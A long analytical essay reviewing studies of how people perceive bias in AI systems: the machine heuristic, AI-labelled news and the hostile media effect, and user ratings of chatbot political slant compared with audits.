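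Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports that most participants noticed no bias when asked whether an AI system treated every racial group equally. They usually became suspicious only when they saw the system perform badly, for instance by misreading Black people's expressions while reading white people's correctly. In the last experiment, which had equal numbers of Black and white participants, the Black participants were more likely to see a problem, but often only when the unhappy faces were Black.

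Sundar thinks people expect machines to be impartial because of the machine heuristic. He says in Rogers's *PSU study* that participants thought the system was simply doing its job of telling happy faces from unhappy ones, and that many who saw it make racially biased errors attributed those errors to a one-time failure.

The experiments are good evidence that people overlook a skewed training set, but weaker evidence that a belief about machines is the reason, because all 12 versions were AI systems. Participants might have missed the skew just as often if a human trainee had learned from the same pictures. Some may not have known that a system can pick up a pattern nobody meant to teach it, and others may have looked only at the expressions because the system was meant to classify those. A general faith in machines also doesn't explain why Black participants noticed more, unless they have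 less of it. They may have looked harder because the errors would affect them.

Users never see the text an AI assistant was trained on, so they can judge the assistant only by its answers. They can easily spot a mistake such as a smiling face labelled "unhappy", but they may not notice when an answer about the minimum wage leaves out two arguments, because everything it does say may be correct.

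### Less biased but less trusted

People often don't prefer a machine even where human prejudice is a danger, which suggests that they either don't expect machines to be impartial or don't want impartiality above all. Researchers call reluctance to rely on algorithms, even when the algorithms predict better than people, "algorithm aversion". They call giving an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's "algorithm appreciation". The same person can show either, depending largely on the task.

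Lee (2018), in *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions*, gave 228 people in the United States a short description of a decision at work made by either a manager or an algorithm. The decisions covered two tasks that seemed to need mechanical skills (assigning maintenance jobs and scheduling shifts) and two that seemed to need human skills (choosing job applicants and evaluating staff). Participants rated the decisions from 1 to 7.

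| Decision | Fairness: manager | Fairness: algorithm | Trust: manager | Trust: algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning maintenance jobs | 6.21 | 5.90 | 5.33 | 5.52 |
| Scheduling shifts | 3.96 | 3.61 | 3.66 | 3.29 |
| Choosing job applicants | 5.78 | 4.20 | 5.37 | 3.55 |
| Evaluating staff | 6.11 | 3.39 | 5.00 | 2.48 |

The differences in perceived fairness between algorithms and managers were not significant for maintenance and scheduling, but they were large for hiring and evaluation. Lee had predicted that algorithms would seem fairer than managers in these two tasks, because a manager's prejudices can affect them most, but the algorithms seemed less fair.

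The participants' comments show that this was not because they thought the algorithm was prejudiced. One expected a computer to be "completely unbiased" in evaluating a call-centre worker, but thought it might misjudge him if he joked with a customer. Others objected that an algorithm would pick applicants by keywords or miss qualities that nobody can measure. They seem to have wanted a fair judge to understand the person as well as be impartial. A few also doubted the algorithm's impartiality, pointing out that people had programmed it.

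*Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions* (Demirdag, 2022) reports four studies, with 3,121 participants, in which people thought algorithmic decisions less biased than human ones but also less trustworthy and less satisfactory. Demirdag calls this bias tolerance, meaning that people know humans are biased but accept it because they value the emotion a human brings to a decision more than they mind the bias. The pattern did not hold for tasks where emotion seemed irrelevant, such as handling data or buying material goods.

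Five more studies by Demirdag, with 2,535 participants, suggest another reason for low trust. People felt they understood how humans decide, but saw algorithms as black boxes. They trusted an algorithm more when they could find out what information it had used.

These results count against a simple version of the common argument that people rely on assistants because they see them as impartial. Perceived neutrality can rise while trust falls. This seems most likely on contested topics such as abortion, which call for the kind of judgement that people think machines lack. The comparison is imperfect because Lee's participants imagined an algorithm with power over someone's job. A user who asks an assistant about abortion can still make up her own mind, so she has less to lose if the machine fails to understand her.

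### Assistants that seem human

The algorithms in most of these experiments chose headlines, flagged posts or sorted applicants, but did not hold conversations. Sundar expected conversation to make a difference. In 2008 he suggested that a human-like interface would weaken the machine heuristic, and that people would switch between treating a computer as a machine and sensing a social presence in it. An impersonal machine would be more credible when selecting news, and a social one in emotional matters. His example of the second was Ramona, an early online chatbot that strangers readily confided in. By this reasoning, a warm and chatty assistant should seem less objective than a plain one.

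Experiments that credit a text to ChatGPT are inconclusive because participants read a single text without talking to the chatbot. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory debated it live with a chatbot. Some knew it was an AI, while others thought they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. The chatbot had the same instructions in every case.

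The researchers expected the AI label to make the chatbot seem more neutral and so more persuasive, but it did neither. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 percentage points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by about 13 among those who thought they were talking to a person. People also rated the supposed human about half a standard deviation more neutral. The comparison leaves out 87 participants who doubted that their partner was human, but they differed from the rest only in gender, and the effect remained when the researchers controlled for gender.

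The machine heuristic had not disappeared. Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, those who believed more strongly in machine qualities found it more neutral (a correlation of 0.51) and changed their minds more (0.33). However, Ballot and colleagues asked about these beliefs after the debate, so enjoying it may have improved people's opinion of machines. Overall, the AI label still made the chatbot seem less neutral, which suggests that people now associate "AI" with other things as well.

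The result may not apply to every topic. An earlier experiment used a similar method on conspiracy theories in general and found that the label made no difference. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about AI when their health is at stake, and that bad experiences and bad publicity have made them warier of chatbots over time. They also doubt that ideas drawn from news recommendation systems apply to chatbots. Another explanation could be specific to this experiment. The supposed student or journalist wrote like a language model, and may have seemed unusually calm and even-handed for a person arguing about COVID-19, while the same manner would not have been surprising in an AI.

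Other recent evidence goes against Sundar's suggestion that people see a computer either as a machine or as a social being. In August 2026, Cheng, Lam and colleagues had 520 Americans discuss a difficult personal decision, about work or a relationship, with a partner labelled as AI or as another participant (*LLMs as Oracles*, 2026). The partner was always a language model. Participants asked it to supply a judgement, interpretation, decision or script, rather than help them come up with their own, in 20.0% of messages to the supposed AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed human.

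Part of the gap may reflect how the partners behaved, since the "human" partners were models that the researchers had told to play a person. Politeness could also explain it, because telling a stranger to decide for you is more awkward than telling a machine. But the gap is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance to let machines handle subjective matters. People in the AI group had also offered metaphors for AI before the conversation, and those who chose warmer metaphors were more likely to ask for a verdict. Cheng and colleagues take this to mean that the public now sees AI as both warm and competent, and that the combination encourages people to ask it for verdicts.

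People can seek advice from someone they don't consider neutral. They take decisions to a trusted friend, for example, because he is on their side. If users turn to an assistant for the same reason, even a strong preference for its advice on a contested topic would be weak evidence that they think it impartial.

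## Whether an AI label makes political news seem less biased

News organisations used software to write routine stories about sport, share prices and the weather before ChatGPT existed, and some later tried it on politics. Researchers wondered whether readers who suspect journalists of bias would suspect a machine less. In their standard experiment, everyone reads the same article and only the byline changes. The researchers assign the bylines at random, so the groups should be alike on average, and any difference in their ratings comes from the byline.

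The University of Florida's *People Trust Human Journalists Over Algorithms* describes an early experiment. In 2016 Frank Waddell, a journalism researcher there, showed 129 people a four-paragraph report of a poll on Virginia's presidential primary. Some saw the byline "Kelly Richards, Reporter" and others "Automated Insights, Robot Reporter". Those who saw the robot byline found the article less credible, less newsworthy and lower in quality. A second experiment, with 182 people, suggested that readers doubted the robot because it seemed less human, and so less able to do what they saw as a human's job. Waddell also thought that readers who expect a machine to be objective and free of errors might be disappointed by an ordinary news story.

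These ratings measured quality and credibility. A reader could consider the robot a poor reporter and still believe it favoured no candidate in the primary, so later experiments measured perceived bias directly.

### The hostile media effect

Most of the later experiments start from the hostile media effect, which Vallone and colleagues first described in 1985. In their study, partisans judged even-handed coverage hostile to their side, while people without a side judged it neutral. This may be because partisans remember the passages that hurt their cause better than those that help it, or because they hold unwelcome arguments to a higher standard. For example, a supporter of tariffs might remember mainly the paragraph on higher prices from a balanced article.

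A related tendency, the relative hostile media effect, appears when an article really is slanted. Both sides may notice the slant, but the side it hurts thinks it is larger than the other side does.

Who readers think wrote an article can affect how biased it seems as much as the text does. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Gunther and Liebhart gave partisans in the dispute over genetically modified food an article credited to either a journalist or a student. The hostile media effect was strong with the journalist's byline and absent with the student's.

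A machine source might weaken the effect for either of two reasons. Readers may assume that a machine has no ideology (the machine heuristic), so partisans don't look for a hidden agenda. Or readers may not take a machine seriously. Jia and Liu (2021), in *Algorithmic or Human Source?*, based their prediction on the second reason, arguing that the student's article had provoked less suspicion because students have less authority than journalists. Either reason would lead readers to rate the news as less biased, but only the first involves a belief that machines are impartial.

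### Tests on guns, abortion and Donald Trump

The clearest evidence that an AI byline reduces perceived bias comes from *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?*, which reports two preregistered experiments run in September and November 2022, with final samples of 408 and 789 Americans. Participants read an article on gun regulation that gave three arguments on each side and appeared to come from USA Today. The byline named a journalist called Charlie Miller, an AI called JAMIE, or both. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the author had taken a side. The table shows how much the AI's involvement changed that rating, compared with the journalist's byline alone.

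| Byline and readers | September 2022 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone, all readers | −0.53 | −0.38 |
| AI alone, readers with a negative view of AI | −0.80 | −0.71 |
| AI alone, readers with a moderate view | −0.49 | −0.39 |
| AI alone, readers with a positive view | −0.25 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |
| AI and journalist, all readers | 0.07 (not significant) | −0.14 (not significant) |

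The overall reductions in perceived bias are small to moderate, at about 0.38 and 0.27 standard deviations. They made readers' judgments more accurate, since the article was balanced. Seeing a slanted article as less biased because of an AI label would be a mistake, but these experiments did not include a slanted article.

The researchers expected people who think well of AI to be the most willing to believe it impartial, but they found the reverse. The AI byline made the news seem less biased to sceptics and made no difference to people who think well of AI. The researchers suggest that sceptics had low expectations and gave JAMIE credit for exceeding them. However, the two groups may be swapped, because a low score on the attitude scale as printed means agreeing that AI will benefit humankind. If the researchers did not reverse the scores, the byline made the news seem less biased to people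 who think well of AI, as the theory predicts.

Part of the reduction could also reflect readers' beliefs about the author rather than a different impression of the text. One bias item asked whether the author opposed gun regulation. A reader who thought the article was slanted might still answer no for JAMIE, believing that a program cannot oppose anything.

Cloudy and colleagues had reached a similar result less directly in 2021. They showed people a Facebook preview of a news story with the headline "8 Key Findings from Newly Released Report on Abortion". An AI byline strengthened readers' belief that machines have qualities such as objectivity, and readers who held that belief more strongly saw less bias. But the preview contained no arguments, so partisans had little to object to. The same team's *AI journalists and reduction of perceived hostile media bias* (2022) reports two more experiments,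 with 235 and 279 US adults, on abortion and COVID-19 vaccine mandates. These found the same links between byline, belief and perceived bias, but the strength of the effect depended on how far the news organisation's politics were from the reader's, and this dependence differed between the two issues.

Statisticians call this an indirect effect and calculate it by multiplying the two links. Suppose an AI byline raises belief in machine objectivity by 0.5 points, and each extra point of belief goes with 0.4 points less perceived bias. The indirect effect is then

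0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2

The byline might also make readers uneasy and so separately add 0.2 points of perceived bias. The two effects would then cancel out, and readers of the AI's article would see as much bias as everyone else, even though the indirect effect was real. The second link is also only a correlation. Researchers randomly assign the byline but not how strongly people believe in machines, and those who believe most may be people who trust sources in general.

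A recent experiment gives some support to that suspicion. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a short tweet, accurate or inaccurate, from the profile of a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic saw less bias and more objectivity, accuracy and credibility. The label had no significant effect on any of these ratings. If the belief worked only by making machines seem fair, it should have been only weakly related to ratings of the human journalist, and the two labels should have produced different results. The labels did produce different results among the strongest believers, but only in an unplanned analysis. Jung and colleagues suggest that people still notice whether a source is human or AI but increasingly judge both alike.

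Jia and Liu's experiment casts more doubt on the idea that a machine can calm partisans. In January 2021 they showed 511 Americans 15 headlines about Donald Trump from a fictional news site: five critical, five neutral and five favourable. The byline named a staff reporter, an algorithm or both. Participants rated each headline from −5 (strongly biased against Trump) to +5 (strongly biased in his favour).

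| Headlines | Reporter: opponents of Trump | Reporter: supporters | Algorithm: opponents of Trump | Algorithm: supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical of Trump | −1.98 | −2.91 | −1.95 | −3.02 |
| Neutral | 0.38 | −0.10 | 0.51 | −0.37 |
| Favourable to Trump | 1.40 | 1.22 | 1.51 | 0.73 |

Trump's opponents thought the neutral headlines favoured him and his supporters thought they did not, which is the hostile media effect. The gap between the two groups was slightly larger for all three kinds of headline when the byline named an algorithm, though the differences between bylines were not significant. A program had generated the headlines and some were clumsy, which may have made readers doubt the reporter's byline.

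This experiment also tested whether an algorithm's byline makes readers miss slant, which the balanced articles could not show. Readers recognised the slant of critical and favourable headlines, such as "Donald Trump Lied About His State of The Union Ratings", and these seemed no closer to neutral when attributed to an algorithm. Such headlines are blunt, however, and slant that comes from leaving out an argument would be harder to see.

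An AI byline can make political news seem somewhat less biased, but not reliably. The size of the effect seems to depend on the reader, the text and how researchers ask the question.

### Less biased but not more believed

When an AI label makes an article seem less biased, readers still may not believe the article more. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) reports an experiment on political stories credited to human or AI journalists. Readers thought the AI journalists were less biased, but they trusted the human journalists more and viewed them more positively. They also found stories and outlets less credible the further an outlet's politics were from their own.

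These answers are consistent, because a reader can think a program has no stake in tariffs and still doubt that it can tell a good estimate of their cost from a bad one.

In Waddell's next study, readers made both judgements. According to Price (2020), in *Adding algorithms in the newsroom can help build trust*, 612 people read a story from Fox News or MSNBC about either the Paris climate agreement or Trump's quarrel with the Khan family, whose son had died serving in the US Army. The byline named a journalist, an algorithm or both. Readers saw less bias when an algorithm was involved, which made the story seem more credible. But according to *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?*, the joint byline also made the author seem less human, which made the story seem less credible. The net result depends on which effect is larger, so similar experiments can easily produce different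 results for credibility.

An experiment on gender-neutral language in Germany shows that a label can make readers more even-handed simply by making them more doubtful. In *Can AI Reduce Motivated Reasoning in News Consumption?*, Wischnewski and Krämer (2022) gave 477 people each an article that argued for or against such language and was attributed to either a journalist or a news algorithm. Participants rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was. In the main analysis, which covered the 394 who held an opinion on the issue, those who agreed with their article rated it more than a point higher on a seven-point scale than those who disagreed with theirs.

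The algorithm's byline narrowed that gap by making welcome articles less believable. The researchers had expected it to make unwelcome articles more believable, but trust in those did not change. Comparison with people who had no opinion suggests that the drop in trust was an improvement of a kind, because readers had been trusting articles they agreed with too much, not distrusting the others. People who thought machines objective and accurate trusted the algorithm's article more, but the average score for that belief was 3.79, just below the midpoint of the scale.

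Even this effect may be fragile. *Does polarizing news become less polarizing when written by an AI?* reports a preregistered experiment in which 508 people read a polarising article that either confirmed or contradicted their views. Readers judged the machine's news and the human's alike, although the researchers had expected them to find a confirming article less credible if a machine had written it, as Wischnewski and Krämer had found.

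If readers valued a machine's neutrality, they should at least prefer the machine to an outlet that supports the other party. Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues tested this with 2,011 Americans in *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (2025). Each participant saw five pairs of invented Facebook posts in which the outlet, author, topic, political slant and number of likes varied at random. Half chose the post in each pair that they found more trustworthy, and half chose the one they would rather read. The outlets were Fox News, CBS News, MSNBC and an invented "AI News", which supposedly worked without human involvement.

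| Outlet | Chosen as more trustworthy | Chosen to read |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the reader's own party | 64% | 58% |
| AI News | 41% | 45% |
| Favours the other party | 40% | 42% |

Republicans trusted AI News about as little as they trusted MSNBC, and Democrats trusted it about as little as they trusted Fox. Participants had never heard of AI News, which probably lowered their trust in it, but the pattern was similar when only the author changed. Posts credited to a named journalist scored 11 points higher on trust than posts credited to AI. Participants trusted neutral headlines as much as headlines that favoured their own party, but they did not treat the AI label as a sign of neutrality.

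### The size of the credibility penalty

Individual experiments disagree about how machine authorship affects the credibility of news. Wang and Huang (2024) combined the results of 30 experiments in a meta-analysis, *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions*, and found that machine authorship made news slightly less credible. A later meta-analysis by Kim, Lee and Park, with 41 effect sizes from 31 studies, also found a small drop in credibility for both the source and the message. These results are compatible with the finding that AI authors seem less biased, because both meta-analyses pooled ratings of credibility, and bias is only one influence on those ratings.

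Some scales make perceived bias hard to separate from other parts of credibility. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Morosoli, van der Goot and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier research in treating source credibility as a combination of qualities, including accuracy, trustworthiness, fairness and freedom from bias. If a label made a source seem less biased but also less accurate, the combined score could stay the same or fall, hiding the drop in perceived bias.

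There is only weak evidence that the penalty is larger for contested topics, even though people think machines lack the judgement those topics require.

- Wang and Huang found no overall effect on readers' evaluations of the news, a separate measure from credibility, but a negative one for social and political topics compared with environmental ones. Environmental news is often political too, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.
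- Kim and colleagues saw a larger penalty for value-laden topics, but the difference was not statistically significant.
- Zoizner and colleagues found the same preferences on abortion and immigration as on the less divisive topics of veterans and infrastructure.
- In an experiment with 207 people, Morosoli and colleagues found that an AI label lowered credibility whatever the topic, but made people less willing to share only political news.
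- Park and Molla found a penalty in every kind of news they tested.

The safest reading is that the penalty is general and small, with perhaps a little more resistance to AI in politics.

The two meta-analyses also disagree about how actual authorship affects the penalty. Wang and Huang found more negative evaluations when a machine had written the text, while Kim and colleagues found a larger credibility penalty when a human had. They analysed different outcomes, but the conflict is still a reason not to rely heavily on explanations of why the penalty varies.

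Some recent experiments find almost no penalty for AI authorship. Ptaszek and Metzger (2026) report in *Equally Credible?* that people judged AI and human authors mostly equally credible, with a slight preference for humans in social media posts. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans judged policy messages equally accurate whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody. However, the label described the AI as an expert, and the researchers deliberately chose policies that were not highly polarised, such as paying college athletes.

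Small changes in wording can matter as well. Florida State University's *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment in which readers found messages labelled "AI-generated" less credible than those labelled "AI-assisted". In the gun experiments, by contrast, only the article credited entirely to AI reliably seemed less biased. As AI does more of the work, readers may become less suspicious of human motives but also less confident that a competent human was in charge. Waddell's 612 readers did not fit this pattern, because they saw the least bias when a journalist and an algorithm had worked together.

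### From news articles to assistants

Label experiments compare people who think an AI wrote a text with people who think a human did, so they measure how beliefs about authorship affect how biased the text seems. A person who asks ChatGPT about tariffs already knows that a machine wrote the answer, and these experiments cannot show how neutral she thinks it is or whether she is right.

Participants whose answers count in these experiments are also more likely to have noticed the label than ordinary readers are. The two gun experiments excluded about a fifth of the people recruited, mainly because those people could not say who the author was. *Marking an informational text as AI-generated does not influence its ratings* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a German experiment on nutrition advice in which only about 42% of those who read the AI-labelled text reported seeing any source. Outside the laboratory,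 an average of 24% of people in nine countries said they had seen an AI label in the past week, according to *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026). A weak effect in an experiment may therefore be even weaker for labelled news in everyday life. This does not apply to assistants, because their users are unlikely to forget that they are talking to an AI.

Readers in these studies also had no part in producing the text, since the researchers picked the topic and gave everyone one finished article. An assistant's user picks the question, and her wording may already favour a side. She can then ask for a missing argument, or object and get the assistant to change its answer. Any of this could change how neutral she thinks it is. An answer that addresses her own concerns might seem fairer than an article for the general public, and an assistant that changes its answer after one complaint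 might seem unprincipled.

Participants also had no prior experience with JAMIE or the "robot reporter", unlike people who use the same assistant every week. The gun experiments finished in the month that ChatGPT appeared, when AI authors were still largely hypothetical to readers.

The closest test with a live conversation is Ballot and colleagues' study, which used debates about COVID-19. The AI label made a chatbot seem less neutral in that study, so a byline's effect on a news story may not carry over to an assistant.

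## Whether users' ratings of slant match the measurements

Most of the articles in the byline experiments were balanced, so readers had little slant to notice. To test whether people can recognise slant, researchers have to show them answers that differ in slant and hide the sources. Two large American studies did this and collected ratings from thousands of people. If users do not notice slant, as is commonly argued, their ratings should correlate only weakly with the slant that audits measure.

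### Two answers side by side

In a study released in May 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) gives two of the questions: whether the United States should put additional tariffs on foreign goods, and whether the federal minimum wage should rise significantly or stay where it is. The Washington Post reused the questions a year later. The researchers showed the models' answers to 10,007 Americans, who made 18 assessments each. That makes 180,126 assessments, or about 250 per model on each question if they were spread evenly.

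Participants compared pairs of anonymous answers, according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*. In Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds*, Grimmer explains that they said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were, and then gave the direction of the bias. A Democrat could therefore report that an answer favoured her own party.

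Most people thought the models leaned left. Harrison reports that on 18 of the 30 questions, they thought nearly all the models' answers leaned that way. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in all eight companies' models and Democrats saw one in seven companies' models, though Republicans thought it was stronger. People rated OpenAI's models as the most slanted, about four times as slanted as Google's, followed by those of Elon Musk's xAI. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

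Fox Business gives scores for two models, where negative numbers mean a lean towards the Democrats. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17. People saw a lean to the left in its answers on 27 topics and none on the other three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02. People saw no slant in its answers on 21 topics, a lean to the left on six and to the right on three.

Raters scored some answers as left-leaning and others as neutral or right-leaning. Asked whether to abolish the death penalty, a model from Alibaba supported abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters placed that answer on the left. *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay by Hall, describes two other answers to the same question, one from Gemini that raters scored as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova that they scored as fairly right-leaning.

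However, the answers people rated were probably more one-sided than the ones users normally get. Schaul notes that the researchers gave the models the Post's instructions but allowed answers longer than the Post's 30-word limit. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, which replicated the Post's test, found that those instructions made answers more one-sided even without the limit.

The choice of questions may also have added to the perceived slant. One asked whether the government should decide what colleges teach "or should academic freedom prevail". The replication's author objects that most conservatives would not accept being described as opposed to academic freedom. People saw a left lean in o3's answers on all but three topics, so they must have seen one on at least eight of the 11 fringe questions the author left out. People may have associated such answers with Democrats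 even where most Republicans would agree with them.

### Telling the models to be neutral

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also tested answers from models they had told to take a neutral stance. A Google model's neutral answer on the death penalty gave strong arguments for both sides and concluded that the country had reached no consensus. According to Harrison, people found the neutral answers less biased and better, trusted them more, and more often said they would consider using the model. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans.

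When the researchers changed how the same models approached a question, the ratings moved in the expected direction. This is better evidence that people respond to slant than a comparison of different companies' models, which may also differ in style, length or accuracy.

But the instruction changed several things at once. The neutral answers used words such as "balance", "careful" and "complex" more often, and a reader could take these as signs of fairness without weighing the arguments. An answer on the minimum wage could call the issue complex and still give three reasons to raise it and one reason not to. To find out which change people noticed, researchers would have to vary the cautious wording while keeping the arguments the same, or vary the arguments while keeping the wording the same.

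### Approval from each side

Stray and colleagues instead measured how much each side of an issue approved of an answer, so that they could apply their standard of maximum equal approval. They collected ten prompts on each of 20 issues, nearly all from Reddit posts, ranging from neutral questions to angry ones. One example was a question about how raising the minimum wage to $15 an hour would benefit anyone.

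Each prompt got eight answers of about 150 words, making 1,600 in all. Five were the default answers of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT-5.4 was instructed to write the other three. Two argued for opposite sides, and the third was balanced, giving each side a paragraph of the same length. The 7,434 participants stated their own positions on four issues and rated one answer on each. The table shows their average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", on a scale from 0 to 1.

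| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Liberal minus conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | −0.26 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

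(Llama's gap is 0.10 rather than 0.11 because of rounding.)

On average, both liberals and conservatives approved of every model's default answers, but liberals approved more, except in Grok's case, where the difference was negligible. Conservatives' lower approval of GPT's default answers must have come mostly from the answers themselves rather than from a general dislike of AI, since both sides approved of the balanced answers almost equally.

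The openly liberal arguments provide a yardstick for the size of the gap. Suppose the gap grows in proportion to slant, and subtract the 0.01 that remains even for a balanced text. GPT's default answers are then about two-fifths of the way from balance to open advocacy for the liberal side:

(0.12 − 0.01) / (0.28 − 0.01) = 0.41

The same calculation gives 0.22 for Gemini and 0.19 for Claude. These figures are rough because people also approve or disapprove of an answer for reasons such as clarity and tone, and nobody has shown that the gap grows evenly.

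The averages also hide differences between issues. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most models' default answers pleased conservatives more than liberals. Grok's answers pleased liberals more on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, and conservatives more on deportation, transgender athletes and taxes on the wealthy. Grok's average gap of 0.01 is small partly because these opposite leans cancel out.

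Conservatives and liberals each rated balanced answers about 8% lower than answers that argued their own side. Conservatives gave the balanced answer 0.68 and the one on their side 0.74, while liberals gave 0.69 and 0.75. Stray and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that a balanced assistant could keep partisan users. But the gap reached 26% for conservatives on abortion, and 14% for liberals on moving money from the police to social services. The balanced answers on these issues gave both sides equal space, so Stray and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to people who objected to hearing from the other side at all.

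### Slant or mere disagreement

People who call an answer biased may only mean that they disagree with it. Stray and colleagues found evidence of this when they had participants rate whether they approved of an answer and whether it was fair, was biased against their view, included their view and summarised the issue well. These ratings rose and fell together, as they did in earlier studies of how people judge the news. Stray and colleagues conclude that the ratings all measure one thing, which they describe as ideologically motivated approval.

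On average, people rated an answer that argued only their own side as fair almost as readily as they did the balanced answer, with a difference of at most 2%. For example, a conservative who reads only the conservative case for lower taxes is apparently willing to call it fair. One person's fairness rating is therefore poor evidence that an answer is balanced.

Users' comments also suggest that their perception of slant can differ from the measurements. Stray and colleagues had a language model sort the reasons people gave for liking or disliking an answer. Of those who strongly liked a one-sided answer, 14% praised it for presenting both sides, and of those who strongly disliked a balanced one, 45% called it one-sided. This looks like the hostile media effect, in which people with strong views see balanced coverage as biased against their side.

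But very few people strongly disliked the balanced answers, so it is fairer to multiply the share of ratings that were strongly negative by the share of those that complained of one-sidedness.

| Type of answer | Strongly disliked | Of these, called one-sided | Share of all ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing one side | 14% | 60% | 8.4% |
| Default | 7% | 49% | 3.4% |
| Balanced | 4% | 45% | 1.8% |

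Participants complained of one-sidedness more than four times as often about one-sided answers as about balanced ones, with the default answers in between. The count leaves out people who noticed a slant but didn't mind it, so it probably understates how many noticed. Some comments were precise. One participant thought Claude's answer on birthright citizenship was biased because it called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend".

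A better way to separate slant from disagreement is to ask whether people see slant that favours their own side. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, Democrats said that most companies' models favoured Democrats. Disagreement cannot explain this, because if "biased" only meant "I disagree", Democrats would have rated left-leaning answers as neutral or even too conservative. Disagreement can explain why Republicans saw a larger slant, which is consistent with the relative hostile media effect.

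The agreement between the parties has limits. In a later run of the study, covering major models released by late summer 2025, Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in only three of five models, according to *AI's Political Architecture*. Participants may also have expected AI to lean left before they read anything. Westwood told the Post that both "Democrats and Republicans don't trust AI to be neutral". That expectation could have pushed all the ratings to the left, but it could not have made OpenAI's models seem more slanted than Google's, because participants did not know which company had made which model.

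Agreement between Democrats and Republicans about which way an answer leans also does not show that the answer is unfair. Both know that abolishing the death penalty is a Democratic position, so they can label an argument for it Democratic without deciding whether it treats the other side fairly. Even an accurate report of economists' views on tariffs might strike both parties as Democratic, now that Republican leaders support tariffs. Hall acknowledges that people may not see a correct answer as neutral, or may see an incorrect one that way. He suspects that an assistant may seem biased only because it sounds as if it is just stating the facts.

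The two studies appear to disagree about whether people want neutrality. Hall reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated answers they considered unslanted much higher in quality than answers slanted towards either party. Participants in Stray and colleagues' study gave their highest approval to answers that argued their own side. These findings are compatible if people often fail to notice slant in answers they agree with. Hall grouped answers by how people had rated them, so his "unslanted" group could include one-sided answers that readers found reasonable. His result is therefore the better guide to whether people prefer text that seems balanced. Stray and colleagues' result is the better guide to whether people prefer text that is balanced, because they grouped answers by how the model had been told to write them.

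### Ratings and audits compared

If people detect slant, developers whose models look most slanted in audits should also get the most lopsided ratings. We can compare Stray and colleagues' approval gaps with Anthropic's even-handedness scores for five developers. The even-handedness scores come from an automated audit of matching requests from opposite sides. The most neutral model on each measure is ranked 1.

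| Model family | Approval gap | Rank | Even-handedness score | Rank | Difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 0.01 | 1 | 96% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude | 0.06 | 2 | 94–95% | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini | 0.07 | 3 | 97% | 1 | 2 |
| Llama | 0.10 | 4 | 66% | 5 | 1 |
| GPT | 0.12 | 5 | 89% | 4 | 1 |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. We square the differences in rank, add them up (1 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 8) and put the total into the standard formula, where n is the number of developers:

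1 − (6 × 8) / (n × (n² − 1)) = 1 − 48 / 120 = 0.6

This suggests moderate agreement, but five developers are too few to establish it. Chance alone would produce a correlation of 0.6 or more about one time in six, since 21 of the 120 possible orderings of five items match a given ordering at least this well. The correlation is also sensitive to small differences in the scores. eWeek's *Anthropic*, a news article on the scores, calls the gaps between the Claude, Gemini and Grok models "basically a statistical tie", and treating the three as tied raises the correlation to 0.78. The two studies also tested different versions of most of the models, such as GPT-5 in Anthropic's audit and GPT-5.4 in the ratings. The calculation illustrates how one could test the claim, but a proper test would have people and auditors judge the same answers.

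The Post's test comes closer to this because it reused the questions from the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, though with newer models and shorter answers. In both a reporter's reading in 2026 and ordinary people's ratings in 2025, OpenAI's models leaned furthest left and Google's were the most balanced. Ordinary people rated DeepSeek's models close to neutral, but in the Post's test those models leaned almost as far left as OpenAI's. DeepSeek's models may have changed in the intervening year, or the tight word limit may have affected them more than it affected other models.

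OpenAI's own audit found less bias in GPT-5 than in the company's earlier models, but a later GPT model still had the largest approval gap in Stray and colleagues' study. Both results could be right, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its own earlier models, while the study used participants' ratings to compare the later model with its rivals. OpenAI may also have reduced the kinds of bias its automated grader measures more than the kinds that readers notice.

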